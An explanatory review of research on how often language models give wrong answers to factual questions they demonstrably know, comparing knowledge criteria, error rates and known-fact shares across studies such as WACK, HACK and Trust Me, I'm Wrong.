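# How often language models get facts wrong that they know

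## What counts as a known fact, and two ways to count the errors

Large language models get many facts wrong because they never learned them. But they also get facts wrong that they state correctly when someone rewords the question, asks it again or asks it in another format. Researchers have counted these errors in several ways, and their figures range from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent.

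In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for the technical term for a solid figure with five flat faces. When the prompt began with three example questions and answers, the model correctly replied "pentahedron". When the prompt instead asked for accurate, factual answers, the model replied "pentagon", which is a flat shape. Nothing in the new prompt was false or misleading, and the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that hold what it has learned, were the same both times.

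A known-fact error, such as "Pentagon", is a wrong answer about a fact that the same model passes a study's test for knowing. If the model fails that test, the wrong answer is an ignorance error. Both are called hallucinations, a loose term in the field for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Papers call known-fact errors by different names, including HK+, semantic illusion and recall failure, and each name comes with its own test.

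### How a model arrives at an answer

Most of the evidence comes from closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters, without search or supplied documents. A wrong answer therefore can't be caused by a bad search result. Studies often take these questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google.

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens turn up more often, and lowering it makes them turn up less often.

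Choosing one token at a time can lead a model away from the answer to which it gives the highest overall probability. Suppose the first token of a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the first token of the right answer 0.35, and that the wrong start leads equally often to two different wrong names, while the right start leads to the right name 95% of the time. The right answer then has an overall probability of about 0.33, against 0.20 for each wrong one, but greedy decoding still produces a wrong one because it picks the most likely token at each step. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why a single generated answer cannot settle what a model knows. Another is that the answer may change with the phrasing of the question.

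Many recent models also generate intermediate text, called thinking, before the final answer. Older models do something similar if the prompt asks them to reason step by step. Thinking sometimes helps a model recall a fact that it fails to give directly, so the number of known-fact errors in a study depends partly on whether the researchers turned thinking on.

### Tests that stand in for knowledge

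Researchers cannot directly observe what a model knows. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *HACK* that researchers do not know what knowledge a model encodes, and that it is unclear whether existing methods capture it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that if a model never produces a fact, an outside observer cannot tell whether the fact is in the parameters but inaccessible, or was never in the training data. Every study therefore relies on a substitute test, called its knowledge criterion. Six families of these criteria are in use.

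The strictest criterion requires the right answer every time. In the experiment that produced the pentagon, Simhi and colleagues generated one answer by greedy decoding and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and they counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right. A much more lenient criterion requires only one right answer. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings, and counted a fact as known if any answer was right.

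*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with the kind of text from which it probably learned the fact. The paper used a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer, and called the fact encoded if the model could usually complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact placed at the end of the passage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model a hint by starting its reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue.

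Harder questions depend on several facts at once, so they need a different approach. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description, and asked about the relevant facts in separate "component questions". A model that answers the component questions correctly but picks the wrong scientist had the facts available and failed to apply them.

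The remaining family of methods uses the model's internal states. Gekhman and colleagues trained an internal classifier, a small model that predicts whether a given answer is correct from a language model's hidden states (the intermediate values it computes before its output). They measure knowledge as the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the classifier scores the right answer higher.

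These criteria disagree on some facts. If a model gets a fact right in four attempts out of six, the any-wording criterion counts it as known, but Simhi and colleagues set it aside as neither known nor unknown. Such facts made up only about 5% of a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The strict test rejects facts that the model often produces, because a model that gives the right answer in half of its samples has only about a 3% chance of getting five in a row. The lenient test can let in lucky guesses. If attempts were independent, an answer with a 2% chance would appear at least once in 100 attempts 87% of the time. Attempts with the same model are far from independent, so the real risk is hard to state, but it grows with the number of attempts. Sok and colleagues warn that the first token, given as a hint, itself carries information about the answer, and that a correction does not on its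 own show that the model had encoded the fact.

### Error rate and share of errors

Once researchers have a criterion for what a model knows, they can report its errors on known facts in two ways. The error rate on known facts is the percentage of the facts the model knows that it gets wrong under a given prompt. The known-fact share is the percentage of all the model's errors that are on facts it knows. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages with the same numerator, the number of known-fact errors, but their values can be very different.

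A short formula links them. Let k be the fraction of facts that the model knows, r its error rate on known facts and u its error rate on unknown facts. Out of N questions the model knows the answer to kN and gets rkN of those wrong. It does not know the answer to the other (1 − k)N and gets u(1 − k)N of those wrong. N cancels, which leaves

known-fact share = rk / (rk + u(1 − k))

The table shows the formula's results for 2,000 questions if the model misses 5% of the facts it knows and all of the facts it does not know (r = 5%, u = 100%).

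| Facts known (k) | Known-fact errors | Ignorance errors | All errors | Known-fact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 1,400 | 1,430 | 2% |
| 70% | 70 | 600 | 670 | 10% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 195 | 49% |

The models in the top and bottom rows are equally reliable on what they know, but the bottom one makes about a seventh as many errors. Known-fact errors make up 2% of the total in the top row and almost half in the bottom row. The share can therefore rise simply because a model has learned more facts. It can rise even if the model also becomes more reliable. With k at 95% and r down to 2%, the share is still 28%.

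The effect is so large because, by the formula, the ratio of known-fact errors to ignorance errors equals (r/u) × k/(1 − k). The last factor grows from 0.43 at k = 30% to 19 at k = 95%, and without limit as k approaches 100%. If a model knows nearly everything in a test set, almost any remaining unreliability will account for most of its errors.

Values of k do differ this much between models. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with one billion parameters, encoded 15% of the facts in their benchmark, while the 27-billion-parameter version encoded 77%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%. As the Gemma models grew, a rising fraction of their errors concerned encoded facts. The formula predicts this rise even if r stays constant.

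In practice r probably does change. A larger model probably adds mostly rare facts, since smaller models already have the popular ones, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall rare facts less reliably even when they encode them. The average error rate on known facts could therefore rise even if the larger model does no worse on any fact the smaller one knew. Neither number alone is a good measure of progress.

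In the counts that Simhi and colleagues published for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate on known facts and the known-fact share of all errors move in opposite directions. These results are for the accuracy prompt and leave out partly known facts. On TriviaQA, the model knew 68% of the facts and missed 5.3% of those, which accounted for 842 of its 8,198 errors, or 10%. On Natural Questions, it knew only 32% of the facts and missed 11.9% of those, but these misses were only 5% of its errors because ignorance errors were so much more numerous.

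Those counts treat every fact that the model missed in all six attempts as an error, which fixes u at 100%. Other studies count errors differently, and the result depends heavily on how they treat abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it is unsure. If a study doesn't count abstentions as errors, a model that abstains often will have a u well below 100%. Halving u doubles the share in the table's top row to 4% and raises it in the bottom row from 49% to 66%, even though the model handles the facts it knows just as before.

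### Why the share matters

Users can judge how far to trust a model on facts it knows from its error rate on those facts. For developers, the known-fact share is the upper limit, under a given criterion for knowing, on the share of current errors that could be corrected without adding knowledge. To correct the rest, a model needs more training, more parameters or an outside source such as a search engine. It could also abstain, which avoids a false statement but leaves the question unanswered.

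Some evidence suggests that simple fixes work better on known-fact errors than on ignorance errors. When Simhi and colleagues added a short instruction to be factual and precise, it corrected between 9% and 51% of known-fact errors, depending on the model and the original prompt, and at most about 3% of ignorance errors. Part of that gap comes from how they selected the errors, since they counted an error as known-fact only if the model could answer the question under another prompt. The instruction also left most known-fact errors uncorrected in nearly every setting, so 51% is not a good estimate of what it would usually correct.

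Much of the published research does not collect the information needed to estimate the share. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. By their classification, 41 tested whether errors persist when the prompt changes and 50 did not. The audit lists 48 papers as finding that fixing errors requires external knowledge or retraining, at least in part. The test would be most useful in these papers, but 41 of the 48 had not run it, a higher share than in the full set. The audit's headline figure covers only papers that define hallucination as a factual error and also deal with the model's uncertainty. Papers of this kind that conclude new knowledge is necessary make up 15% of the 91, and most of them (11% of the 91) never checked whether a different prompt would have been enough.

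The "not tested" category includes papers to which the question does not apply, so these counts somewhat overstate how often papers neglect it. Researchers do seem to think the question matters. Kim and colleagues also asked 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper which distinctions matter most for classifying errors, and 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it.

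## Errors that appear when the prompt changes

A direct way to find known-fact errors is to confirm that a model knows a fact and then ask for it again under a different prompt. Simhi and colleagues did this in 2024 with a procedure they called WACK, short for "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge". They found the pentagon error this way and made the first systematic measurement of how common such errors are. The models gave wrong answers for between 4% and 24% of the facts they knew, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt.

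### How the procedure works

The published counts cover 24,001 questions from TriviaQA and 22,886 from Natural Questions, all with answers of at most five tokens. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, three open models from 2024, on these questions. All three are base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

In the first step, the researchers put three solved examples before each question, such as the capital of France with the answer "Paris". Their six-answer test used one greedy answer and five sampled ones. Each answer stopped after five tokens and had to match the question set's listed answer word for word. A fact counted as unknown if all six answers were wrong, and the researchers set aside the 3–5% of questions with mixed results. By this test, the models knew 65–67% of the TriviaQA facts and 31–35% of the Natural Questions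 facts.

In the second step, the researchers asked for the known facts again with a changed prompt. This time they took a single answer by greedy decoding and recorded a known-fact error if it did not contain the listed answer. The greedy answer in the first step was right by definition, so repeating the original prompt would have produced no errors. Every error in the second step therefore comes from a change in the prompt.

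### From a request for accuracy to three false answers

The 2024 paper used four kinds of prompt. The mildest was a request for accuracy, in ten versions written by ChatGPT, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." The second, also in ten versions, was a request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother or an Australian who opens with "Crikey". The third was a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions and Bob answers them. The test is very hard, and half marks are enough to pass. Each of these prompts included one solved example with a correct answer.

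The harshest prompt included three example questions, all with false answers. One might give Berlin as the capital of France, or helium as the element with the symbol H. After examples like these, Mistral gave red as the colour of the stars on the American flag, and Llama named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of reunited Germany.

In October 2025, Simhi and colleagues published a follow-up, *HACK*, to study errors under harmless conditions. It dropped the false answers and added 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. These included short requests such as "Please help me with the next questions!", a set of instructions that GPT-4o wrote to fit common advice on prompting, and 50 paraphrases of those instructions. The rates for "realistic" prompts come from ten of the 56.

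The table gives the percentage of known facts that each model got wrong. The realistic column comes from *HACK* and the false-answer column from the 2024 paper. The other three columns are identical in both papers.

| Questions | Model | Realistic | Accuracy | Character | Alice and Bob | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma | 3.73% | 3.97% | 4.05% | 4.22% | 15.92% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 5.21% | 5.32% | 4.85% | 6.18% | 10.58% |
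| TriviaQA | Mistral | 4.94% | 4.94% | 5.93% | 6.38% | 18.34% |
| Natural Questions | Gemma | 7.07% | 8.24% | 8.97% | 8.98% | 23.52% |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 10.59% | 11.86% | 12.57% | 13.91% | 15.69% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 9.16% | 9.67% | 12.52% | 12.32% | 21.75% |

*HACK* summarises its results as 3–14%, compared with 4–24% in the previous year's paper. The top of the range fell because *HACK* did not use the false-answer prompt, not because the models had improved. The two papers share most of their numbers, so *HACK* does not independently confirm the earlier results.

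The false-answer figures are also the hardest to interpret. A base model tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, so after three wrong answers in a row, it may give a fourth because it is imitating them and not because it failed to recall the fact. The 3–14% range is a better guide to ordinary use.

Within that range, the question set matters more than the wording. Under realistic prompts, all three models got known facts wrong about twice as often on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. Gemma's four error rates on TriviaQA differ by at most half a percentage point, even though one prompt asks for strict accuracy and another suggests that half marks are enough. One possible reason for the gap is that the models know fewer of the Natural Questions facts, and may recall those they do know less reliably. Another is that Natural Questions has more questions with several defensible answers, which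 affects the grading.

### The share of all errors

Neither paper reports what fraction of all errors these known-fact errors make up, but their counts are enough to work it out. Llama knew 15,829 TriviaQA facts and missed 5.21% of them under realistic prompts, which is about 825 errors. It did not know another 7,356 facts. If it missed all of those too, it made 8,181 errors in total, about 10% of them on facts it knew. The same calculation gives lower shares for the other models and for Natural Questions.

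| Questions | Model | Known-fact errors | Unknown facts | Known-fact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma | 600 | 6,991 | 7.9% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 825 | 7,356 | 10.1% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 765 | 7,650 | 9.1% |
| Natural Questions | Gemma | 559 | 13,762 | 3.9% |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 745 | 14,739 | 4.8% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 651 | 14,689 | 4.2% |

All three models have a higher error rate and a lower share on Natural Questions, as Llama did under the accuracy prompt.

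The facts that the researchers set aside could change these figures considerably. Llama got 816 TriviaQA facts right in some of the six attempts but not all, and the researchers didn't test it on those facts again under the new prompts. If it missed all 816, the share would rise from 10% to 18% counting them as known, or fall to 9% counting them as unknown. Both figures are extremes, because Llama would presumably get some of these questions right under a new prompt. If it missed half of them and they count as known, the share is about 14%. On Natural Questions, where 1,109 facts were set aside for the same reason, the share could be anywhere from 4.5% to 11%.

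Although these questions are a small part of the whole set, there are nearly as many of them as there are known-fact errors. Leaving them out barely changes the error rate on known facts, but it could almost double the share.

The share depends much less on the assumption that a model misses every unknown fact than on the test for whether it knows a fact. Even if Llama got 3% of the unknown facts right under the new prompts, its TriviaQA share would rise only from 10.1% to 10.4%. A looser test, like the any-wording test of Kim and colleagues, would count some of the 7,356 unknown facts as known.

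With the false-answer prompt, the share of errors that involve known facts is highest for Mistral on TriviaQA, at 27%. So even when the prompt contains three false statements, errors from ignorance outnumber errors on known facts by more than two to one.

### Different models miss different facts

If some facts were hard to retrieve, different models should miss the same ones. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing which facts two models missed, counting only facts that both models knew. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

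The index for two models' errors on known facts was between 0.09 and 0.16, which means that two models with the same number of errors had about 17–28% of them in common. (The denominator must be the facts that at least one of the models got wrong. *HACK* describes it as all facts that both models know, but then the index could not reach 0.09 on TriviaQA.) The 2024 paper, whose comparison included the false-answer prompt, reported values from 0.1 to 0.36. The models agreed far more about which facts they knew, with an index of around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

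An overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 is small, but larger than chance would produce. Two models that each missed a random 5% of their shared facts would have an index of about 0.03, and at 10% it would be about 0.05. Some facts seem easier to get wrong than others, whatever the model. Still, most of a model's errors on facts it knows are specific to that model, so a list of them is a poor test for another model.

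When the same model was given two different prompts, the Jaccard index between its two sets of errors was 0.29 to 0.47. If the two sets are the same size, 45–64% of the errors under one prompt recur under the other. Changing the wording leaves the number of errors roughly the same but changes many of the errors.

An error rate such as 5% is fairly stable across mild prompts, so a developer could use it to predict how many known facts a model will miss under a new prompt of the same kind. But the model doesn't miss exactly the same facts each time. If it misses 5% under each of two prompts and the errors overlap this much, it misses about 7–8% across the two prompts combined, and every further prompt can add more. The share of known facts that a model will get wrong under some ordinary wording must therefore be higher than the rate for any single prompt, but neither paper estimates how much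 higher.

### Errors made with high certainty

Many methods for catching false answers look for signs of uncertainty and have the model abstain when they find them. These methods would miss cases where a model knows a fact but gives a wrong answer with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for these errors and calls them CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence".

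They measured certainty in three ways. The first is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely token. The third is semantic entropy, for which a separate model groups a set of sampled answers by meaning. The entropy is low, indicating high certainty, if most of the probability falls on one meaning.

All three measures give a continuous score, so the researchers needed a cut-off between certain and uncertain. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they chose the value that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. The equal numbers make the test stricter. Wrong answers are rare in the natural mix, so the best cut-off there would be lower, to keep the many right answers above it, and more errors would count as certain.

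Between 10% and 40% of known-fact errors still scored above the certainty threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the analysis with more prompts and found 9–43%. For Mistral, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions when certainty was measured by first-token probability, and 11.2% and 20.0% when it was measured by semantic entropy. Multiplying the first-token shares by Mistral's error rates under realistic prompts suggests that it makes high-certainty errors on roughly 1% of the facts it knows on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions.

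"Certain" is relative here, because the cut-off depends on how certain the model is when it answers correctly. In one setting, the cut-off for Mistral was a probability of 0.5. The sample errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* include one that Llama made with a probability of 0.42 and one that Gemma made with 0.31, which few people would call certain. The word fits better for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to answer users' requests. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the errors from its instruction-tuned version had a probability of 0.9 or more.

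High-certainty errors also recur more often when the prompt changes. On TriviaQA, Llama's high-certainty errors under two prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.27, against about 0.04 for random selections of the same number of errors. Simhi and colleagues take this as evidence that high-certainty errors are a distinct group and not noise. But they also report an index of 0.18 for the same number of Llama's least certain errors, which weakens that evidence because much of the consistency is not specific to high-certainty errors.

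To see whether size helps, the researchers compared Gemma-2-9B with Gemma-2-27B, which is three times as large. The larger model's errors on facts it knew had similar certainty scores, in some cases slightly higher. The comparison does not show whether the larger model made more or fewer of these errors.

### Whether the method creates the errors

The second step differs from the first in more than its wording, so the method could cause some of the errors. Grading is one possible source, because an answer that stops after five tokens may end before it gives the fact, and exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

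Simhi and colleagues checked forty random answers that they had graded as hallucinations and found that one was essentially correct. That is 2.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 13%. At 13%, Llama's error rate under realistic prompts on TriviaQA would fall only from 5.2% to about 4.5%. But their description of the check does not separate known-fact errors from ignorance errors, and grading mistakes may not be equally common in both.

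*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* provides a better test, because it allowed ten tokens in the second step and filtered the errors. The filters removed any answer that contained a synonym of the listed one, shared more than half of its word stems or differed from it by only a couple of letters, among other things. They took out between 10% and 45% of the errors, and the researchers call them very harsh. The counts that remain make it possible to recalculate the rates for the Alice and Bob prompt, which both studies used:

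| Model | TriviaQA, 2024 grading | TriviaQA, stricter grading | Natural Questions, 2024 grading | Natural Questions, stricter grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama | 6.2% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral | 6.4% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

The later study drew on a larger pool of questions, so not all of the difference comes from grading. Still, the rates drop by more than a third on TriviaQA and by about a fifth to a quarter on Natural Questions. Some of the original errors were probably correct answers that the grading missed, but most still count as errors under a test designed to exclude doubtful cases.

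The same counts give rates for instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use. Across two prompts and both question sets, they missed 5–20% of the facts they knew, compared with 2–11% for the base models. Grading may again explain part of that gap, since instruction-tuned models tend to phrase answers more freely and the researchers reported more trouble with exact matching for them.

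No filter of this kind can correct a faulty answer key. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six sample errors, one for each model, and two of them are correct answers. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. That is the standard term in ecology, but the question set lists "biodiversity". When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the instruction-tuned Gemma answered Molly Parker. Parker played her in the 2018 series, but the listed answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. Six hand-picked examples can't show how common this is. Faulty answer keys probably inflate the count of high-certainty errors most, since models tend to give correct answers a high probability.

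The other possible source is the prompt. Simhi and colleagues list inducing the errors as a main limitation of their work, and they used the realistic prompts to address it. They found similar requests in collections of real conversations with chatbots, including one for help with a "tricky question". They also asked four graduate students to rate how neutral the prompts sounded, from 1 for completely neutral to 5 for strongly leading. The realistic prompts averaged 2.56, halfway between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral", and prompts written to get around a model's safety rules averaged 3.60. Scoring as more neutral than those prompts is weak evidence of neutrality. The error rates are stronger evidence against the concern, since a plain request for accuracy produces nearly as many errors as the story about Alice and Bob.

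But that similarity could also come from the number of solved examples, which show a base model what form the answer should take. Every prompt in the second step except the false-answer prompt had one solved example, while the knowledge test had three. When the researchers varied the knowledge test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, removing the examples changed the label of about 20% of the facts. Changing the temperature, the number of samples, the length of the answers or the choice of examples changed only about 2–4%, judging from the averages they report. Going from three examples to one is a smaller change than removing them all, but it could account for some of the errors under every mild prompt.

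Neither paper reports results for a prompt with one solved example and no added text, which would separate the effect of the introduction from that of the number of examples. The 3–14% therefore measures how often models get a known fact wrong when both change together. It shows that known-fact errors occur without misleading prompts, which a steering experiment in *HACK* also supports, but not how many of them the wording alone would cause.

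## Errors that disappear on rewording or resampling

Simhi and colleagues started with facts that a model knew and looked for wrong answers. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues instead started with wrong answers and looked for any condition, such as a new wording or another random sample, under which the same model answered correctly. They found such a condition for 62% of the errors they examined. The counts from Simhi and colleagues imply a share of only about 4–10% under realistic prompts, but their six-answer test for knowledge is much stricter.

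The reverse design gives models many more chances at questions they got wrong but never retests those they got right, even though a right answer may have been a fluke. Kim and colleagues also do not publish how many questions the models got right at the first attempt, so their figures give a known-fact share but no error rate on known facts.

### Three labels for a wrong answer

The study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short, difficult factual questions. The researchers kept only questions with a short, unambiguous answer. In their basic prompt, they asked the models for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%.

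The researchers then varied the wording, the instruction and the decoding. They used 30 paraphrases written by an AI model, which they checked for hints. All three instructions were to give only an answer, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." The five decoding settings were greedy decoding and four kinds of sampling, which used a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 and chose only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% or 95% of the probability.

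Each error then fell into one of three groups. It was "recovered" if the model gave the right answer under at least one condition. It was "uncertain" if the model never answered correctly but at least once declined to answer or gave a confidence of zero. It was "never recovered" if the model gave a definite wrong answer every time. (The paper calls these groups semantic illusion, expressed uncertainty and confabulation, respectively.) A question that a model gets wrong 20 times, declines nine times and gets right once therefore counts as recovered.

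Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. The second time, they added a fourth instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but also told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows both results for ten variants of each question. Its last column leaves out the uncertain group, because the researchers do not count expressed uncertainty as hallucination.

| Instructions | Recovered | Never recovered | Uncertain | Recovered share without the uncertain group |
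|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that demand an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% | 63% |
| The same three and one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |

These percentages combine both models and both question sets, and the paper doesn't report them separately, even in its appendices. The recovered share could be much higher on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA, in which case the total would depend on how many questions came from each. The researchers also describe their questions as a controlled set with candidates for each label, but they don't give the numbers. The 62% may therefore partly reflect how they chose the questions, so it is not a safe estimate for the errors users would encounter.

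The paper also leaves unclear how many attempts "ten variants" means. Its formal definition counts every combination of paraphrase, instruction and decoding setting as a variant, but its practical advice refers to ten paraphrases. Ten paraphrases under three instructions and five decoding settings would produce 150 answers per question.

### When the model may say it does not know

The fourth instruction reduced the never-recovered group from 36% of errors to 4%, and nearly all of that group moved to the uncertain label. Most errors that look like ignorance in the first row of the table are therefore closer to forced guesses than to false beliefs that the model states whatever the prompt. The first three instructions asked only for an answer, and the model gave one, but when the prompt allowed it to express uncertainty, it did so at least once.

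"At least once" is a low bar here too. If the researchers combined every instruction with every paraphrase and decoding setting, the model had 50 chances per question to answer "I don't know" under the new instruction, and it had to do so only once. The 32% therefore doesn't measure how often a model would abstain if a user added this sentence to a prompt.

The split also can't show how many correct answers are lost by inviting the model to abstain. A model that is allowed to abstain may decline questions it would otherwise get right, but a question stays in the recovered group if the model answers it correctly under any of the other three instructions. Adding an instruction could therefore only raise the recovered share or leave it unchanged, and the share rose by two points.

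When a model expresses uncertainty about a fact, the fact may be missing from the model, or the model may encode it too weakly to produce it reliably.

The errors remaining in the 4% are the hardest to catch. On average, seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed 34% of the never-recovered errors under the first labelling and 50% under the second. Inviting the models to abstain had moved most of the doubtful answers to another group, leaving those they gave without any sign of doubt.

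The last column of the table matters most when comparing published shares. Excluding the uncertain group raises the recovered share from 63% to 94%, almost entirely because it removes about a third of the errors from the denominator.

### Why more variants can only raise the share

An error counts as recovered once the model gives one right answer, so adding variants can only lower the never-recovered share. Kim and colleagues therefore treat that share as an upper limit on the facts that the models cannot access, and they advise others to do the same.

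This limit falls with every new attempt, and it would be of little use if it kept falling quickly. To see when the labels settle, the researchers compared labels based on smaller subsets of the 30 paraphrases with labels based on all 30. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they are identical. Kappa reached about 0.8 with ten paraphrases. Agreement followed a similar curve for three other models, Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B.

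The decoding settings mattered less. Llama gave identical text under different settings only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy decoding or a low temperature, which takes far less computation than the full procedure.

Even with a kappa of 0.8, many errors can change label. If ten variants recover 62% of errors, and every error is either recovered or not, that level of agreement means thirty variants would recover about 71%, so about a quarter of the never-recovered errors would change label. This is close to the paper's own figure of 18–24% for errors that move from never recovered to recovered, a fraction that levels off as the number of variants grows.

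Some movement is expected because the models rarely get even the recovered questions right. On the median recovered question, Gemma answered about five of 30 variants correctly (a success rate of 0.17) and Llama about four (0.13). At those rates, the chance of getting no right answer in ten independent attempts is 16% for Gemma and 25% for Llama. With thirty attempts, both chances fall below 2%.

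These low success rates also show that this kind of knowledge is weak. A model that answers a question correctly 17% of the time would pass a six-out-of-six test on it about once in 40,000 attempts. Most recovered errors therefore concern facts that the model usually gets wrong, unlike the pentagon error, where the model reliably gave the right answer until the prompt changed.

### How much could be luck

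The main objection to such a lenient test is that a model can pass it by guessing. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a fact it doesn't know on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Such guesses could in principle account for much of the 62%.

In multiple-choice tests there is a standard correction for lucky guesses. *CLADE* (2026), a paper on how models answer when the documents they receive lack the answer, used it on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. The model was right 25.1% of the time, when random choice would give 20%. If a is the accuracy and c the success rate of pure chance, the fraction of facts that the model really knows is

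k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

which comes to about 6% here. Most of the model's right answers were lucky.

An open question has no fixed list of options, so nobody knows how often a guess would be right. If 5% of guesses were right, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten independent attempts (c) would be 40%. The formula would then reduce the main result from a recovered share of 62% to a true share of 37%.

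That scenario can be tested against the data. If the model had an independent 5% chance of guessing an unknown fact correctly on each attempt, going from ten attempts to thirty would raise the recovered share from 62% to about 86%. The labels from ten variants would then agree poorly with those from thirty, with a kappa of about 0.4, but Kim and colleagues found about 0.8. And if "ten variants" really means 150 answers, such guessing would leave fewer than one error in a thousand unrecovered, but 36% remained. So on many of the facts they lacked, the models must have had a much lower chance than 5% or repeated the same wrong guess.

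The success rates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. If a model were guessing with a 5% chance of being right each time, then among the questions it got right at least once in thirty attempts, the median number of right answers would be two, and only about 8% of the questions would reach four. The study's medians of four and five are clearly higher.

But guesses can be right much more than 5% of the time. A model that picks at random from six plausible answers is right 17% of the time, the same as Gemma's median. Many trivia questions have a short list of plausible answers, such as the planets or a country's recent prime ministers. A model could recover most of these by luck within the first ten attempts, and the labels would then stop changing, just as they do when the model knows the answers. Half of the recovered questions have success rates of 17% or lower, and one right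 answer in thirty is weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

Kim and colleagues checked the paraphrases by comparing the probability that a model gave the right answer after a paraphrase with the probability after the original question. The difference centred on zero for both recovered and never-recovered errors, so the paraphrases are unlikely to have leaked hints. The check doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because a paraphrase with no new information still gives the model another try.

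Error-correction methods offer more indirect evidence. The study gave its methods only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recovered errors that they flagged, but only about 4% of the never-recovered ones, so the labels clearly predict which errors are easy to fix. But part of the gap can be explained without assuming that the model knows the answers, because any method that makes the model answer again gives it a new attempt. If the model gets a question right 17% of the time, a new attempt has a 17% chance of being right, whether the model is recalling the answer or guessing.

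Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of the never-recovered errors, more than other methods did but a smaller share than they corrected of the recovered errors. If never-recovered errors come from missing facts, outside information should help with them most. Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps less because it often doesn't contain the missing fact. They also found that some methods that work on a model's internal states, without outside facts, corrected a few never-recovered errors, so the model may contain some of those facts even though no wording they tried produced them.

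A better test for luck would compare how often a model gives the right answer with how often it gives each wrong one. If it gives six different answers about equally often, and one is right, it is probably guessing. If the right answer comes up five times in thirty and no wrong answer comes up more than twice, the model must have learned something that favours the right one. The paper reports only how often the models were right, so its recovered share may include much partial knowledge and some luck.

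### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Researchers can also sort errors by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer, rather than whether it ever gives the right one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of each question fixed and used greedy decoding for the main answer. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5 and used a separate language model to compare their meanings. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers meant the same thing and "inconsistent" otherwise.

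The tests covered five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. As the models grew, the number of varying errors fell sharply, while the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

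The total number of repeated errors can stay level as models grow even though the errors change. Qwen2.5-7B made 4,638 repeated errors on TriviaQA and 952 on SciQ. The 72-billion-parameter version repeated the same wrong answer on only 14% and 22% of those questions, respectively. It also made repeated errors that the smaller model did not. Some of these may be on questions where a smaller model gave several different answers and the larger one repeated one wrong answer, but the study did not track individual questions across model sizes.

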